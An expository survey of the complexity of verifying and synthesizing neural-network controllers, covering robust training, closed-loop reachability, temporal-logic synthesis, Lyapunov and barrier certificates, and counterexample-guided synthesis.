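Without the test v, a program that can change every weight could choose a useless network that gives every input the same label. Even in the network built from the second formula, where a is the only adjustable weight, allowing other values of a would break the proof. If a is −1, the first bracket, "a or b", becomes step₁(b − 2), which is 0 whether b is 0 or 1. The whole formula is then false for every input, so the network is robust. But −1 stands for neither true nor false, so we can't conclude anything about the original formula from the network's robustness.

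In practice, the usual condition is a minimum accuracy on labeled examples. This is also quick to check, so the problem would stay in Σ₂ᴾ. The proof does not show that the problem with this condition would still be among the hardest in that class, because the proof relies on weights of 0 or 1 in a network that is otherwise fixed.

Wurm's 2026 paper covers a more practical variant called repair, where the task is to make a network meet a specification by changing at most k weights. The problem is in Σ₂ᴾ if the new weights come from a finite grid of values. Wurm conjectures, but does not prove, that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

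*The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) studies a version in which the network must reproduce a given function, so a constant network is usually not a solution. The program gets a stock of numbers and a limit on the number of neurons, and decides how to connect the neurons and where to put each number. If the network must match a given logical circuit on every input of zeros and ones, the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete even with four neurons. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on robustness or on Marro and Lombardi's particular construction. It still depends on restricting the weights, because the circuits in this proof are simple to reproduce with unrestricted real weights.

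The same paper shows that a problem of the form "there is, for all" can still be easier than Σ₂ᴾ. Suppose the network must match another ReLU network on every real-valued input, and the limit on neurons is a fixed number. A polynomial number of test inputs can then distinguish any two candidates that compute different functions. All candidates that pass the tests therefore compute the same function, so they are either all correct or all incorrect.

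The program can therefore check separately whether any candidate passes the tests and whether any candidate that passes them disagrees with the target somewhere else. If the first answer is yes and the second is no, the problem has a solution. Each is an NP question, so two calls to an NP solver decide whether a solution exists, without the hardness that comes from nesting one question inside the other.

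A small change to the target brings the nesting back. If the network only has to stay within 1 of the target for inputs between 0 and 1, the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete again, even with no hidden neurons. The form of a specification alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard synthesis is, because the difficulty also depends on whether a short list of tests can replace checking every input.

### The assumption about the hierarchy

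The gap between verification and synthesis depends on the unproved conjecture that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ. A proof of P ≠ NP would show that no polynomial-time method can verify every network, but it would not establish the gap. Marro and Lombardi's two problems belong to different classes only if NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

The recent proof of VP ≠ VNP does not fill this gap, though it is closely related. It concerns the permanent, a sum of products of the entries of a matrix. As Computational Complexity explains, a program that could compute permanents quickly could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including synthesis. The proof shows that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. But such a circuit has to give the right formula for all numbers, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*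 (2026) points out, while an ordinary computer can manipulate zeros and ones in any way and so has far more room for shortcuts.

Most complexity theorists expect the conjecture to hold, so relying on it is probably the least worrying limitation of the result. A more serious one is that the worst cases may not resemble any network that people would train.

### Ordinary training is hard in the worst case too

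People routinely train neural networks even though training is hard in the worst case. Ordinary training means finding weights that bring the total error on a finite set of examples below some threshold. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that this problem is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which means it is equivalent in difficulty to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

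The polynomials arise because weights in successive layers multiply each other. In a network with one hidden neuron that passes its value on unchanged, an input x gives the output v·w·x, where w is the first weight and v is the second. To fit an example with input 1 and output 1, the weights must satisfy v·w = 1. Abrahamsen and colleagues build networks and data sets that combine many such constraints with sums such as a + b = c, which together can express any system of polynomial equations.

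Their proof uses specially designed connections between neurons, and the same examples would be easy to fit if every neuron in one layer were connected to every neuron in the next. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs. With a single output, the problem is only NP-complete.

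They also showed that some sets of whole-number examples can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights. The digits of such weights never end, so nobody can simply write down a solution for someone else to check. This is one reason to doubt that the problem is in NP.

Wurm's 2026 paper traces the difficulty to the products of weights and neuron values rather than to the ReLUs. If every neuron passes on its value unchanged, the whole network is a linear function, and the usual verification problems are in P. But if the weights are uncertain, even within very narrow ranges, deciding whether some combination of weights and inputs leads to an unsafe output is ∃ℝ-complete, so no MILP of polynomial size can capture the problem unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

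Real computers store weights with a limited number of digits. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) proved in *Why ReLU?* that training a ReLU network is NP-complete if the weights must have short descriptions. Anyone can then check proposed weights by running the network on every example. Under comparable assumptions, Marro and Lombardi's problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, because checking proposed weights means ruling out every possible attack.

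| Task | Form of the question | Weights with limited digits | Real-valued weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify a fixed network | for all x | coNP-complete | not applicable |
| Fit a set of examples | there is a θ | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Find weights robust at one input | there is a θ such that for all x | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | not classified by Marro and Lombardi |
| Repair a network to meet a specification | there is a θ such that for all x | in Σ₂ᴾ | in ∃∀ℝ |

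The last entry, ∃∀ℝ, is the counterpart of Σ₂ᴾ for real numbers and polynomial constraints. Both entries for repair are upper bounds, so repair could turn out to be easier.

### Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

Despite these results, gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, routinely trains networks with millions of neurons. Abrahamsen and colleagues regard their theorem only as an indication of practical difficulty and point out that engineers rarely need the exact minimum error. Engineers can also make the network larger. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a network with more hidden neurons than examples can always fit the examples exactly, unless two of them give the same input different outputs.

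The worst-case result for robust training may also not apply to practical controllers, because the hard networks in the proof are built to encode logical formulas, and nobody trains a controller to do that. Engineers also choose the network, and can pick one for which a solution is sure to exist. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) gives network sizes that guarantee a solution for sets of labeled examples. If the changes to the inputs are small enough compared with the distance between differently labeled examples, roughly √N parameters are enough to fit N examples robustly, ignoring logarithmic factors. Larger changes require more parameters. At these sizes, the yes-or-no question in Marro and Lombardi's theorem has a known answer, but training still has to find the weights.

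One version of the objection is that hard cases depend on weights lining up exactly, so a little random noise would make them easy. Soltanalian (2026) tests this idea for verification in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. The proof starts with networks that encode logical formulas, with weights between −1 and 1, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight. The gap between safe and unsafe outputs grows with the length of the formula. The combined effect of the noise grows too, but it almost always stays smaller than the gap, so the chance that noise changes the correct answer is below 0.04%.

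Therefore, no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial average running time on every noisy network of this kind, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. Under the same assumption, adding noise does not always make verification easy. But an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The result also does not cover synthesis.

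Marro and Lombardi explain the difference by analogy with logic solvers, which handle many large SAT instances but struggle with "there is, for all" formulas. They conjecture that neural networks follow the same pattern, because trained networks can compute very complicated functions and robustness requires a guarantee for every nearby input.

As further support, Marro and Lombardi list defenses that other researchers soon broke. These were meant to protect against small changes to images, and they include special training methods, detectors for manipulated images and combinations of several weak defenses. The pattern fits the theorem but could have other explanations, some of which Marro and Lombardi mention. For example, an attacker can study the finished defense and needs to fool it on only one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. The failures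 therefore can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the extra layer in the problem.

The success of ordinary training only partly answers the theorem, because failure is easier for an engineer to notice there than in robust training. In ordinary training, running the network on the examples gives the exact error, so gradient descent's lack of a guarantee doesn't matter. Gradient descent may also find good weights in robust training, but testing them with a few attacks does not prove that they are robust. That proof requires a verifier, and the verifier's own problem is coNP-complete. Ordinary training can also often accept a small remaining error, whereas a single counterexample refutes a claim of safety.

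Under standard assumptions, the theorem therefore rules out an efficient method that works for every network and every condition on the weights. Methods could still succeed on networks chosen to make both the search and the proof easy. The theorem applies only to robustness that comes from the weights, and Marro and Lombardi describe a defense that avoids the problem by checking each input when it arrives.

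## Does the gap remain when the controller acts over many steps?

Marro and Lombardi's theorems concern a network that runs once, but a controller in a closed loop runs at every step. This changes little over a modest number of steps, because chaining one copy of the loop per step gives a single deeper network. Over very long or unlimited runs, verification becomes so hard that searching for weights no longer raises the complexity class.

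### How the step limit changes verification

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a simple loop in which a ReLU network's output becomes its next input: x(t+1) = N(x(t)). The state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, and no layer has more than four neurons. The paper asks whether at least one starting state in a given region leads to a target region within T steps. If the target is the unsafe set, such a state is a counterexample, and the loop is safe if none exists.

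The answer depends on whether the limit T on the number of steps is written in unary or binary. A limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks in unary but only ten digits in binary. Complexity theory measures work relative to the length of the input, and a short binary input can cover a very large number of steps, with 60 digits enough for about 10¹⁸.

Finding an unsafe run is NP-complete if the limit on the number of steps is written in unary. A short proof lists the active ReLUs at every step, as it would for a single evaluation of the network. If the limit is written in binary, this list can be exponentially long, and the problem is complete for **NEXP**, the class of questions where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program, however slow, gives the right answer in every case. Proving safety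 is the opposite question, so it is coNP-complete with a unary limit, coNEXP-complete with a binary limit and undecidable without a limit.

The binary result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because NEXP provably contains problems outside P. So no polynomial-time verifier can exist for binary limits. For most controllers with a time limit, though, the unary case is more realistic. A controller that acts ten times a second for a minute takes only 600 steps.

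### How such a narrow network runs a program

The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, it looks up the rule for the current symbol and its internal state, then writes a symbol, changes its state and moves the head one cell.

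The network stores the tape to the left of the head in one number and the rest in another. Ordinary binary digits would not work. The numbers 0.0111… and 0.1 are equal in binary, so two different tapes could look the same. The first digit also jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. Bournez and colleagues therefore write the tape in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. Numbers that begin with 1 then lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that begin with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. The gap gives the network room to change its output gradually. Two formulas read the first digit and remove it:

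- lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4)
- shift(x) = 4x − lead(x)

If the next three symbols are 1, 0 and 1, their digits are 3, 1 and 3. Ignoring the rest of the tape, x = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. The first formula gives 3. The second gives 0.4375 = 1/4 + 3/16, which represents the remaining digits, 1 and 3. Similar operations write a symbol or move the head the other way. One number stores both the machine's internal state and the right half of the tape, and the third number is scratch space.

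Verification must cover every point in a region, and almost none of those points encode valid tapes. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, and its first digit after the point is a forbidden 0. The network might reach the target by accident from such a point. It can't first convert every point into a valid tape, because any continuous function that did so would map the whole region to a single tape.

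Instead, the network uses its fourth number as a flag. It checks the leading digits before each step. If any of them is neither 1 nor 3, the flag rises above zero and never falls back. A starting value of 1/8 immediately raises the flag to 1/2. The target region requires the flag to be zero, so a run can reach it only if every digit the machine has read was valid.

A program that could always decide whether this loop reaches its target could also decide whether any Turing machine halts, which Turing proved impossible. With a step limit, the question becomes whether some tape makes the machine accept within the limit. This is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. Bournez and colleagues show that estimating the worst output with an error below 1/4 is just as hard in each case.

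### Undecidable loops with a controller and a plant

A control system normally has a separate physical part, called the plant. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that verification remains undecidable with a trivial plant, whose next state is whatever the controller outputs. This holds even with a single starting state and a controller with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

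Their controllers simulate programs with two counters and three kinds of instruction: add 1, subtract 1, and jump to another line if a counter is zero. The state consists of the current line number and the two counters, A and B. For each line, a small group of neurons carries out the instruction if that line is the current one and otherwise leaves the state alone. Here is a short program of this kind:

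- Line 0: add 1 to A.
- Line 1: if B is 0, go to line 0.
- Line 2: stop.

Starting from zero, the state (line, A, B) goes through (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. If reaching line 2 counts as unsafe, this loop is safe because B never changes. This case is easy, but no method can decide for every program whether it is safe.

The counters can grow without limit, unlike physical quantities. Limiting the state's range is not enough, because the values in Bournez and colleagues' network stay between 0 and 1 but need unlimited precision. Each shift multiplies the stored number by 4, so an error grows by a factor of about 4ᵏ over k shifts. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 26 tape symbols.

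With limited precision, the problem becomes decidable. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) studies continuous functions made of linear pieces, the kind that ReLU networks compute. If a computer rounds the state to a fixed number of digits after every step, reachability without a step limit is complete for PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A state of four 16-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so a run that has not reached the unsafe set after 2⁶⁴ steps must be repeating itself and will never reach it. A program can therefore check whether a run reaches the unsafe set by storing only the current state and a step counter.

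Undecidability therefore applies to models with exact real numbers, but most verifiers use such models. A common response, described in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), is to compute a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. If this set avoids the unsafe states, the loop is safe. The method is sound but not complete, because the set can include unsafe states that the loop never reaches.

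Unsafe loops are easier to identify than safe ones. Schilling and Zimmermann show that for a class of plants that includes some models of adaptive cruise control, a program can detect every unsafe loop by checking one step, then two, and so on, but it may run forever if the loop is safe.

Stability is undecidable too. A loop is globally asymptotically stable if every start converges to the target state and starts near the target stay near it. For the one-weight controller, this just means that |1.2 − θ| is less than 1. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proved that no program can decide the question for all linear systems with ReLU controllers. The proof uses the saturation function, which cuts off its input at −1 and 1:

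sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary linear system with saturation is stable. Two ReLUs can reproduce the saturation, so the same is true of linear systems with ReLU controllers.

Certificates can still prove that particular systems are stable. Korda demonstrates one method on examples with up to 50 state variables and networks of up to 30 layers. But no program can compute from the weights how complicated a certificate might need to be. If one could, a search up to that limit would decide stability.

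### What the search for weights adds

Synthesis puts "there is a θ" in front of each of these verification problems. Suppose each candidate θ has a description of polynomial length and it is quick to check whether θ performs the task. The classes are then:

| Setting | Verification | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit in unary | coNP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| No step limit, rounded states | PSPACE | PSPACE |
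| Step limit in binary | coNEXP | coNEXP |
| No step limit, exact states, finitely many θ | undecidable | undecidable |

The synthesis column is an inference from standard closure properties of these classes, not a published theorem about controllers. The reasoning for each setting is short:

- **Unary limit.** Counterexamples are short and quick to check, so "there is a θ such that no start is a counterexample" has the form that defines Σ₂ᴾ. A loop of one step can already express Marro and Lombardi's problem, so some cases are as hard as any in that class.
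- **Rounded states.** A program can write down one θ, run the verifier, erase everything and move on to the next θ. It reuses the same memory each time, so a polynomial amount is enough.
- **Binary limit.** To prove that no θ works, one can list a counterexample for each θ. There are exponentially many θ and each counterexample is at most exponentially long, so the whole list is still only exponentially long, as coNEXP requires. With a unary limit, this list would be too long, because coNP allows only polynomial proofs.
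- **No limit.** A program can search for counterexamples to every θ in parallel. If every θ is unsafe, the search eventually ends, just as it does for a single unsafe network. With infinitely many θ it would never end, and the argument would fail.

Synthesis can't be easier than verification in any of these settings, because the condition on the weights might allow only one θ.

Researchers have published similar results outside neural networks. *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (Fearnley, Peled and Schewe, 2012) applies the argument for PSPACE to ordinary programs. If a small program meets a specification, a computer can find it in polynomial memory by guessing a program and checking it. *Complexity of Verification and Synthesis of Threshold Automata* (2020) has a counterpart to the unary case for models of distributed algorithms in which a process acts once the number of messages it has received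 reaches a threshold. Choosing thresholds that make the algorithm correct is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the numbers involved have a limited size.

Verification and synthesis can both be in PSPACE and still take very different amounts of time, because PSPACE limits only memory. If the state is four 16-bit numbers, brute-force verification of one controller has to check at most 2⁶⁴ states. If the controller has 1,000 8-bit weights, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and brute-force synthesis might have to repeat the verification for each one.

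Because the classes are equal, a quick translation can turn any synthesis problem with rounded states into a verification problem about one larger system. But that system might have to run through all the candidates itself, so the translation may not save any time. The classes become equal because verification gets harder, while synthesis gets no easier. The theoretical gap remains for controllers with a realistic time limit, where the unary case applies.

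### Synthesis from temporal logic

Computer scientists have compared synthesis with verification for decades in reactive systems, such as circuits that respond to an endless stream of inputs. They often write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words like "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, use the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. Its specification has three parts:

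- It is always true that at most one client has a grant.
- Whenever client 1 makes a request, client 1 eventually gets a grant.
- Whenever client 2 makes a request, client 2 eventually gets a grant.

Checking a given circuit against an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, while synthesizing a circuit from the formula is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. For an exponent of 10, single exponential time allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, and doubly exponential time allows 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. This gap is proven, whereas the gap between coNP and Σ₂ᴾ depends on an unproved conjecture. Every problem in PSPACE can be solved in single exponential time, and some problems in 2EXPTIME provably cannot.

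The classic method treats synthesis as a game between two players. One chooses the inputs and tries to break the specification, and the other chooses the outputs and tries to satisfy it. A program turns the specification into a game board, which can be doubly exponential in size, and looks for a winning strategy for the player who chooses the outputs.

Finkbeiner and Klein question whether the comparison between synthesis and verification is fair. Some short formulas have only enormous implementations. Complexity is measured against the size of the input, which includes the implementation in verification but only the formula in synthesis, so the work of producing a huge circuit makes synthesis look harder. *Linear Temporal Logic* likewise attributes the doubly exponential bound mainly to how compact LTL is, and adds that the worst case rarely occurs in practice.

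The choice of specification language can change the complexity of synthesis. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) presents two logics that express exactly the same properties as LTL. Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf+ but only EXPTIME-complete, or singly exponential, for PPLTL+.

For some specifications, verification may also be as hard as synthesis. *On Strategies in Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) considers specifications that a system must satisfy after some finite number of steps. Synthesis is still 2EXPTIME-complete, but verifying a system that never stops is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that need at most exponential memory. Nobody has proved that EXPSPACE is smaller than 2EXPTIME, so there is no proven gap in this case.

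### Bounded synthesis

Bounded synthesis, which Finkbeiner and Schewe introduce in *Bounded Synthesis*, sets an explicit limit on the size of the implementation. It looks for a circuit with at most n states and raises n if there is none. The search is still large. An arbiter with two clients can receive four combinations of requests in each state, and for each one it needs one of four outputs and one of n next states. That makes (4n)⁴ⁿ possible circuits, or about 17 million for two states and 3 × 10⁴⁰ for seven.

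A SAT solver can often search the candidate circuits without trying them one by one. To guarantee that no request waits forever, it searches for a proof along with the circuit. The proof assigns a number to each combination of a circuit state and a stage of a possible violation, such as "client 1 is still waiting". The number must rise with each step the wait continues. If the circuit could go around a loop while client 1 kept waiting, some number would have to be larger than itself, so no valid numbering would exist.

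The smallest arbiter has two states and alternates the grants at every step, regardless of the requests. It meets the specification, although Finkbeiner and Klein note that it may not be the best choice in practice. For one component of a real chip's communication system, the game method produced a circuit with 14 states and 61 cycles, while bounded synthesis produced one with 7 states and 19 cycles.

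Limiting the size of the controller can close the complexity gap between synthesis and verification. Fearnley and colleagues consider CTL, another temporal logic, for which synthesis is EXPTIME-complete in general. If the solution has to be a program of polynomial size, finding it and checking it both need only polynomial memory. Whether every achievable CTL specification has such a program is an open question, equivalent to whether PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

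But a size limit can also make synthesis harder. In *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*, Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues start from specifications already given as deterministic automata, which avoids a slow translation from LTL. Finding an implementation of any size then takes only quadratic time, but finding one with at most n states is NP-complete. Limiting the environment to m states as well makes the problem Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

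### Does the objection apply to neural networks?

Finkbeiner and Klein's objection does not explain the gap for neural networks, because an engineer usually chooses the architecture before training, which makes the size of the solution part of both the synthesis problem and the verification problem. The Σ₂ᴾ result therefore does not come from a hidden difference in size. For the same reason, the doubly exponential complexity of LTL synthesis is poor evidence about controllers with a fixed architecture.

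Kupferman and colleagues' result also suggests that insisting on a small network may itself make the search harder. An engineer can try a larger architecture, as bounded synthesis raises n, but needs to know when to stop. LTL synthesis has a theoretical stopping point, because any achievable formula has an implementation with at most doubly exponentially many states. With the weak motor from the one-weight example, no controller can keep the state in the interval when it starts at x = 1, so a search that only enlarged the network would never end.

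## How are a controller and its safety proof found together?

Simulation can't cover every starting state for all time, so most synthesis methods look for a certificate along with the controller. A certificate is a function of the state whose change over a single step proves something about every later step. Much of the extra difficulty of synthesis comes from how the two unknowns, the controller and the certificate, interact.

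### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A Lyapunov function V works like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require it to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(current state)

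After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state must approach the target. In the one-weight example with a gain of 1, each step turns x into 0.2x, so V(x) = x² shrinks to 4% of its previous value. The condition therefore holds for any κ up to 0.96, and this short calculation proves it for infinitely many starting states and any number of steps.

Often the condition holds only in part of the state space. With the weak motor, which can push with at most 0.15, the same controller reduces x² only if |x| is below 0.75. This still proves that the system converges from all of those states, because each step brings the state closer to 0 and so keeps it in that range. In general, the program looks for a set V(x) < ρ in which every step reduces V. A state in that set therefore stays in it, so the set is a certified part of the region of attraction (the starting states from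 which the system converges to the target).

A barrier certificate B proves safety without proving convergence. It has to meet three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state
- B > 0 at every unsafe state
- if B ≤ 0 now, then B ≤ 0 after one step

Suppose the state starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and must stay between −1 and 1. The function B(x) = x² − 0.5 meets the first two conditions. A gain of 0.2 meets the third because it leaves every state where it is. But that gain has no Lyapunov function, because V cannot fall if the state never changes.

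With either kind of certificate, the verifier checks a single step over a region and no longer needs a limit on the number of steps. Synthesis means finding a controller and a certificate that satisfy the one-step conditions for all x in the region, a problem with the same form as robust training.

### Why the second unknown causes trouble

Linear systems show the effect of the second unknown most clearly. Control theorists often describe a system by its rate of change instead of its next state:

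ẋ = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of state variables, ẋ is how fast they change, and A and B are fixed matrices. A linear controller u = Kx multiplies the state by a matrix of gains K, which gives the loop ẋ = (A + BK)x. This loop is stable exactly when some V(x) = xᵀPx proves it, where P is a symmetric matrix with

P ≻ 0 and (A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) ≺ 0

The first condition makes V positive away from the target, and the second makes it fall. If K is known, both conditions are linear in P. A program can set the left side of the second condition equal to minus the identity matrix, solve the resulting linear equations for P and check that P is positive. These steps take polynomial time.

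If K is unknown too, the term PBK multiplies one unknown by another. The second condition is then a bilinear matrix inequality, which is linear in P for a fixed K and in K for a fixed P, but not in both together.

The set of controllers that stabilize a system can be nonconvex, meaning that a point between two members of the set may lie outside it. Suppose a motor sets how quickly a cart's acceleration changes, and the controller is u = −(a·acceleration + b·speed + c·position). By a standard criterion, the loop is stable exactly when a, b and c are positive and ab > c. The gains (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0.9) work because 1 > 0.9, and (10, 10, 99) work because 100 > 99. The gains halfway between them, (5.5, 5.5, 49.95), fail because 30.25 is less than 49.95. Convexity matters because it lets efficient solvers improve a solution step by step without getting stuck before reaching the best one.

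A change of variables makes this problem convex again. Let Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ. Multiplying the second condition by Q on the left and on the right gives

AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0, with Q ≻ 0

Both conditions are now linear in the unknowns Q and Y. Once a solver finds them, K = YQ⁻¹ is a stabilizing controller and P = Q⁻¹ is its proof. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) note in *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization* that such a program has polynomial size. So in this case, finding a controller and checking one both take polynomial time.

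The trick stops working when the gains have limits. For example, an engineer might want every entry of K to lie between −1 and 1 so that the controller doesn't amplify sensor noise too much. In the new variables, this becomes a limit on the entries of YQ⁻¹, which are not linear in Y and Q. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in 1997 that finding a stabilizing K is NP-hard if each entry must lie in a given interval, according to Löfberg's *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard* (2026). Checking a given K still takes polynomial time, so limits on the gains are enough to create a gap between verification and synthesis unless P = NP.

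In 1995, Toker and Özbay proved that deciding whether a bilinear matrix inequality has a solution is NP-hard in general. Some special cases are easier, such as unrestricted state feedback, which also leads to a bilinear matrix inequality but can be solved efficiently using the change of variables. Products of unknowns therefore suggest that a problem may be hard, but they don't prove it.

### When the controller cannot see the whole state

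A controller often measures only part of the state, such as position but not speed. With measurements y = Cx and a controller u = Ky, the loop becomes ẋ = (A + BKC)x. The same change of variables gives Y = KCQ, but a K that satisfies this equation may not exist for the Q and Y that a solver finds. A 1995 survey that Ahmadi and colleagues quote called this design problem "the most often mentioned specific open problem" in control theory.

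In the autumn of 2026, Löfberg, Ahmadi and colleagues, and Barkai and Shames (2026, *On the NP-Hardness of Unconstrained Static Output Feedback Stabilization*) each proved that finding a stabilizing static output feedback gain K is NP-hard even without limits on the gains. Liu (2026), in *Computational complexity of static output feedback stabilization*, then proved that the problem is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which also contains ordinary neural network training with real-valued weights. Ahmadi and colleagues started from a proof that ChatGPT 5.6 produced in one attempt, and worked with the model to make it shorter and easier to follow.

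Löfberg's proof uses the same stability criterion as the cart. It starts from an NP-complete ordering problem called Betweenness, which gives a list of requirements such as "b lies between a and c" and asks whether some order of the items meets them all. Each item gets one gain. For each requirement, Löfberg builds a small system with three state variables for which the criterion ab > c turns into

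N·(gain of b − gain of a)·(gain of c − gain of b) > 1

where N is a fixed positive number. The left side is positive only if both differences have the same sign, which means that b's gain lies between the other two. With three items, N is 8. Gains of 2, 4 and 6 for a, b and c give 8·2·2 = 32, which passes. If b and c swap gains, the result is 8·4·(−2) = −64, which fails.

The last step combines the small systems into one large system. The small systems oscillate at such different frequencies that they barely affect each other, so a gain matrix stabilizes the large system only if it meets every requirement. A fast method for finding stabilizing gains would therefore also solve the ordering problem quickly.

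Finding K can be NP-hard even when the gains don't need to be precise. Liu shows this with a family of systems in which every solvable system has a solution with all gains equal to 1 or −1. These solutions also tolerate errors in every gain at once, up to a fixed size that does not shrink as the systems grow. Precision can be a separate obstacle. Ahmadi and colleagues present other systems that have stabilizing gains, but no polynomial-time program can write those gains as ordinary fractions, even if P = NP.

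Liu also shows that a program can find stabilizing gains in polynomial time, however many state variables there are, if only a fixed number of independent gain parameters affect the loop's stability. But the exponent in the time bound grows with the number of these parameters, and even small neural controllers have hundreds of weights. Liu's theorems also cover only linear gains. A network can respond to measurements in ways that no gain matrix can, so neither the hardness results nor the fast method carries over to it directly.

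### Counterexample-guided synthesis

No general change of variables makes the joint search convex for neural controllers and nonlinear systems. Most programs instead alternate between proposals and counterexamples, as in the search for robust weights. Computer scientists first developed this loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), for writing software. Here, the program trains a controller and a certificate until the certificate's conditions hold at a set of sample states, then runs a verifier on the whole region. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program adds it to the samples and trains again.

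Fitting the samples is much like ordinary training. A sample where V should fall but rises by 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total error, while one where V falls adds nothing. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce the total. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive, but reports that it works on many different problems.

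*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) describes the two answers an SMT solver can give. "Unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists, which proves the certificate. "δ-satisfiable" means that some state breaks the conditions or comes within a small tolerance δ of breaking them, so the counterexample may not be real.

False alarms are hardest to avoid near the target, where V and its decrease both shrink to zero. Many programs therefore leave a small ball around the target out of the check. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) checks this ball with a separate calculation based on the system's second derivatives. If the calculation fails, the program rejects the candidate and goes back to training.

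CEGIS may never finish, even if every round of training succeeds. Suppose a program with the weak motor demands that V fall at every state from −1 to 1 except 0:

- The first candidate pushes with up to 0.15 and uses V(x) = x². At x = 0.75, the push exactly cancels the growth, so the state stays still and V doesn't fall. The verifier returns 0.75.
- Training can fix this. If the controller pushes with at most 0.148, the state 0.75 moves outward to 0.752. A function V that peaks at 0.74 and slopes down on both sides falls there. But now the state 0.74 stays still, and the verifier returns 0.74.
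- The next candidate moves the still point to yet another place, and so on.

Any continuous controller that pulls small states toward 0 has such a point, because the state still grows at x = 1. No controller can meet the demand, but for every finite list of counterexamples, some controller handles the whole list. The program therefore keeps finding controllers that handle all the counterexamples so far, without ever reaching an answer.

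A failed search also does not show that no safe controller exists. If the program checked only states from −0.7 to 0.7, its first candidate would pass. In other cases the network may be too small, or gradient descent may have got stuck even though other weights would work on the same samples.

### From SMT solvers to cheap attacks

In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao used this loop with an SMT solver to find linear controllers together with neural Lyapunov functions. Yang and colleagues report that the method struggled with more than two state variables. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues similarly trained neural controllers together with neural barrier certificates, including a five-neuron controller that keeps a car near its line.

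Solvers struggle with these problems because they have to analyze V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x), the value of the certificate V at the next state minus its value at the current state. The first term composes the controller π, the dynamics f and the certificate, so the expression can be complicated even when all three are simple.

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, switched to mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). They approximated the dynamics with another neural network, which made the whole expression piecewise linear. This let them synthesize neural controllers as well as neural Lyapunov functions, but the proof applies to the approximate dynamics. Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, avoided this problem by enclosing the true dynamics between linear bounds. They also found many counterexamples with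 gradients, which takes much less computation than calling a solver.

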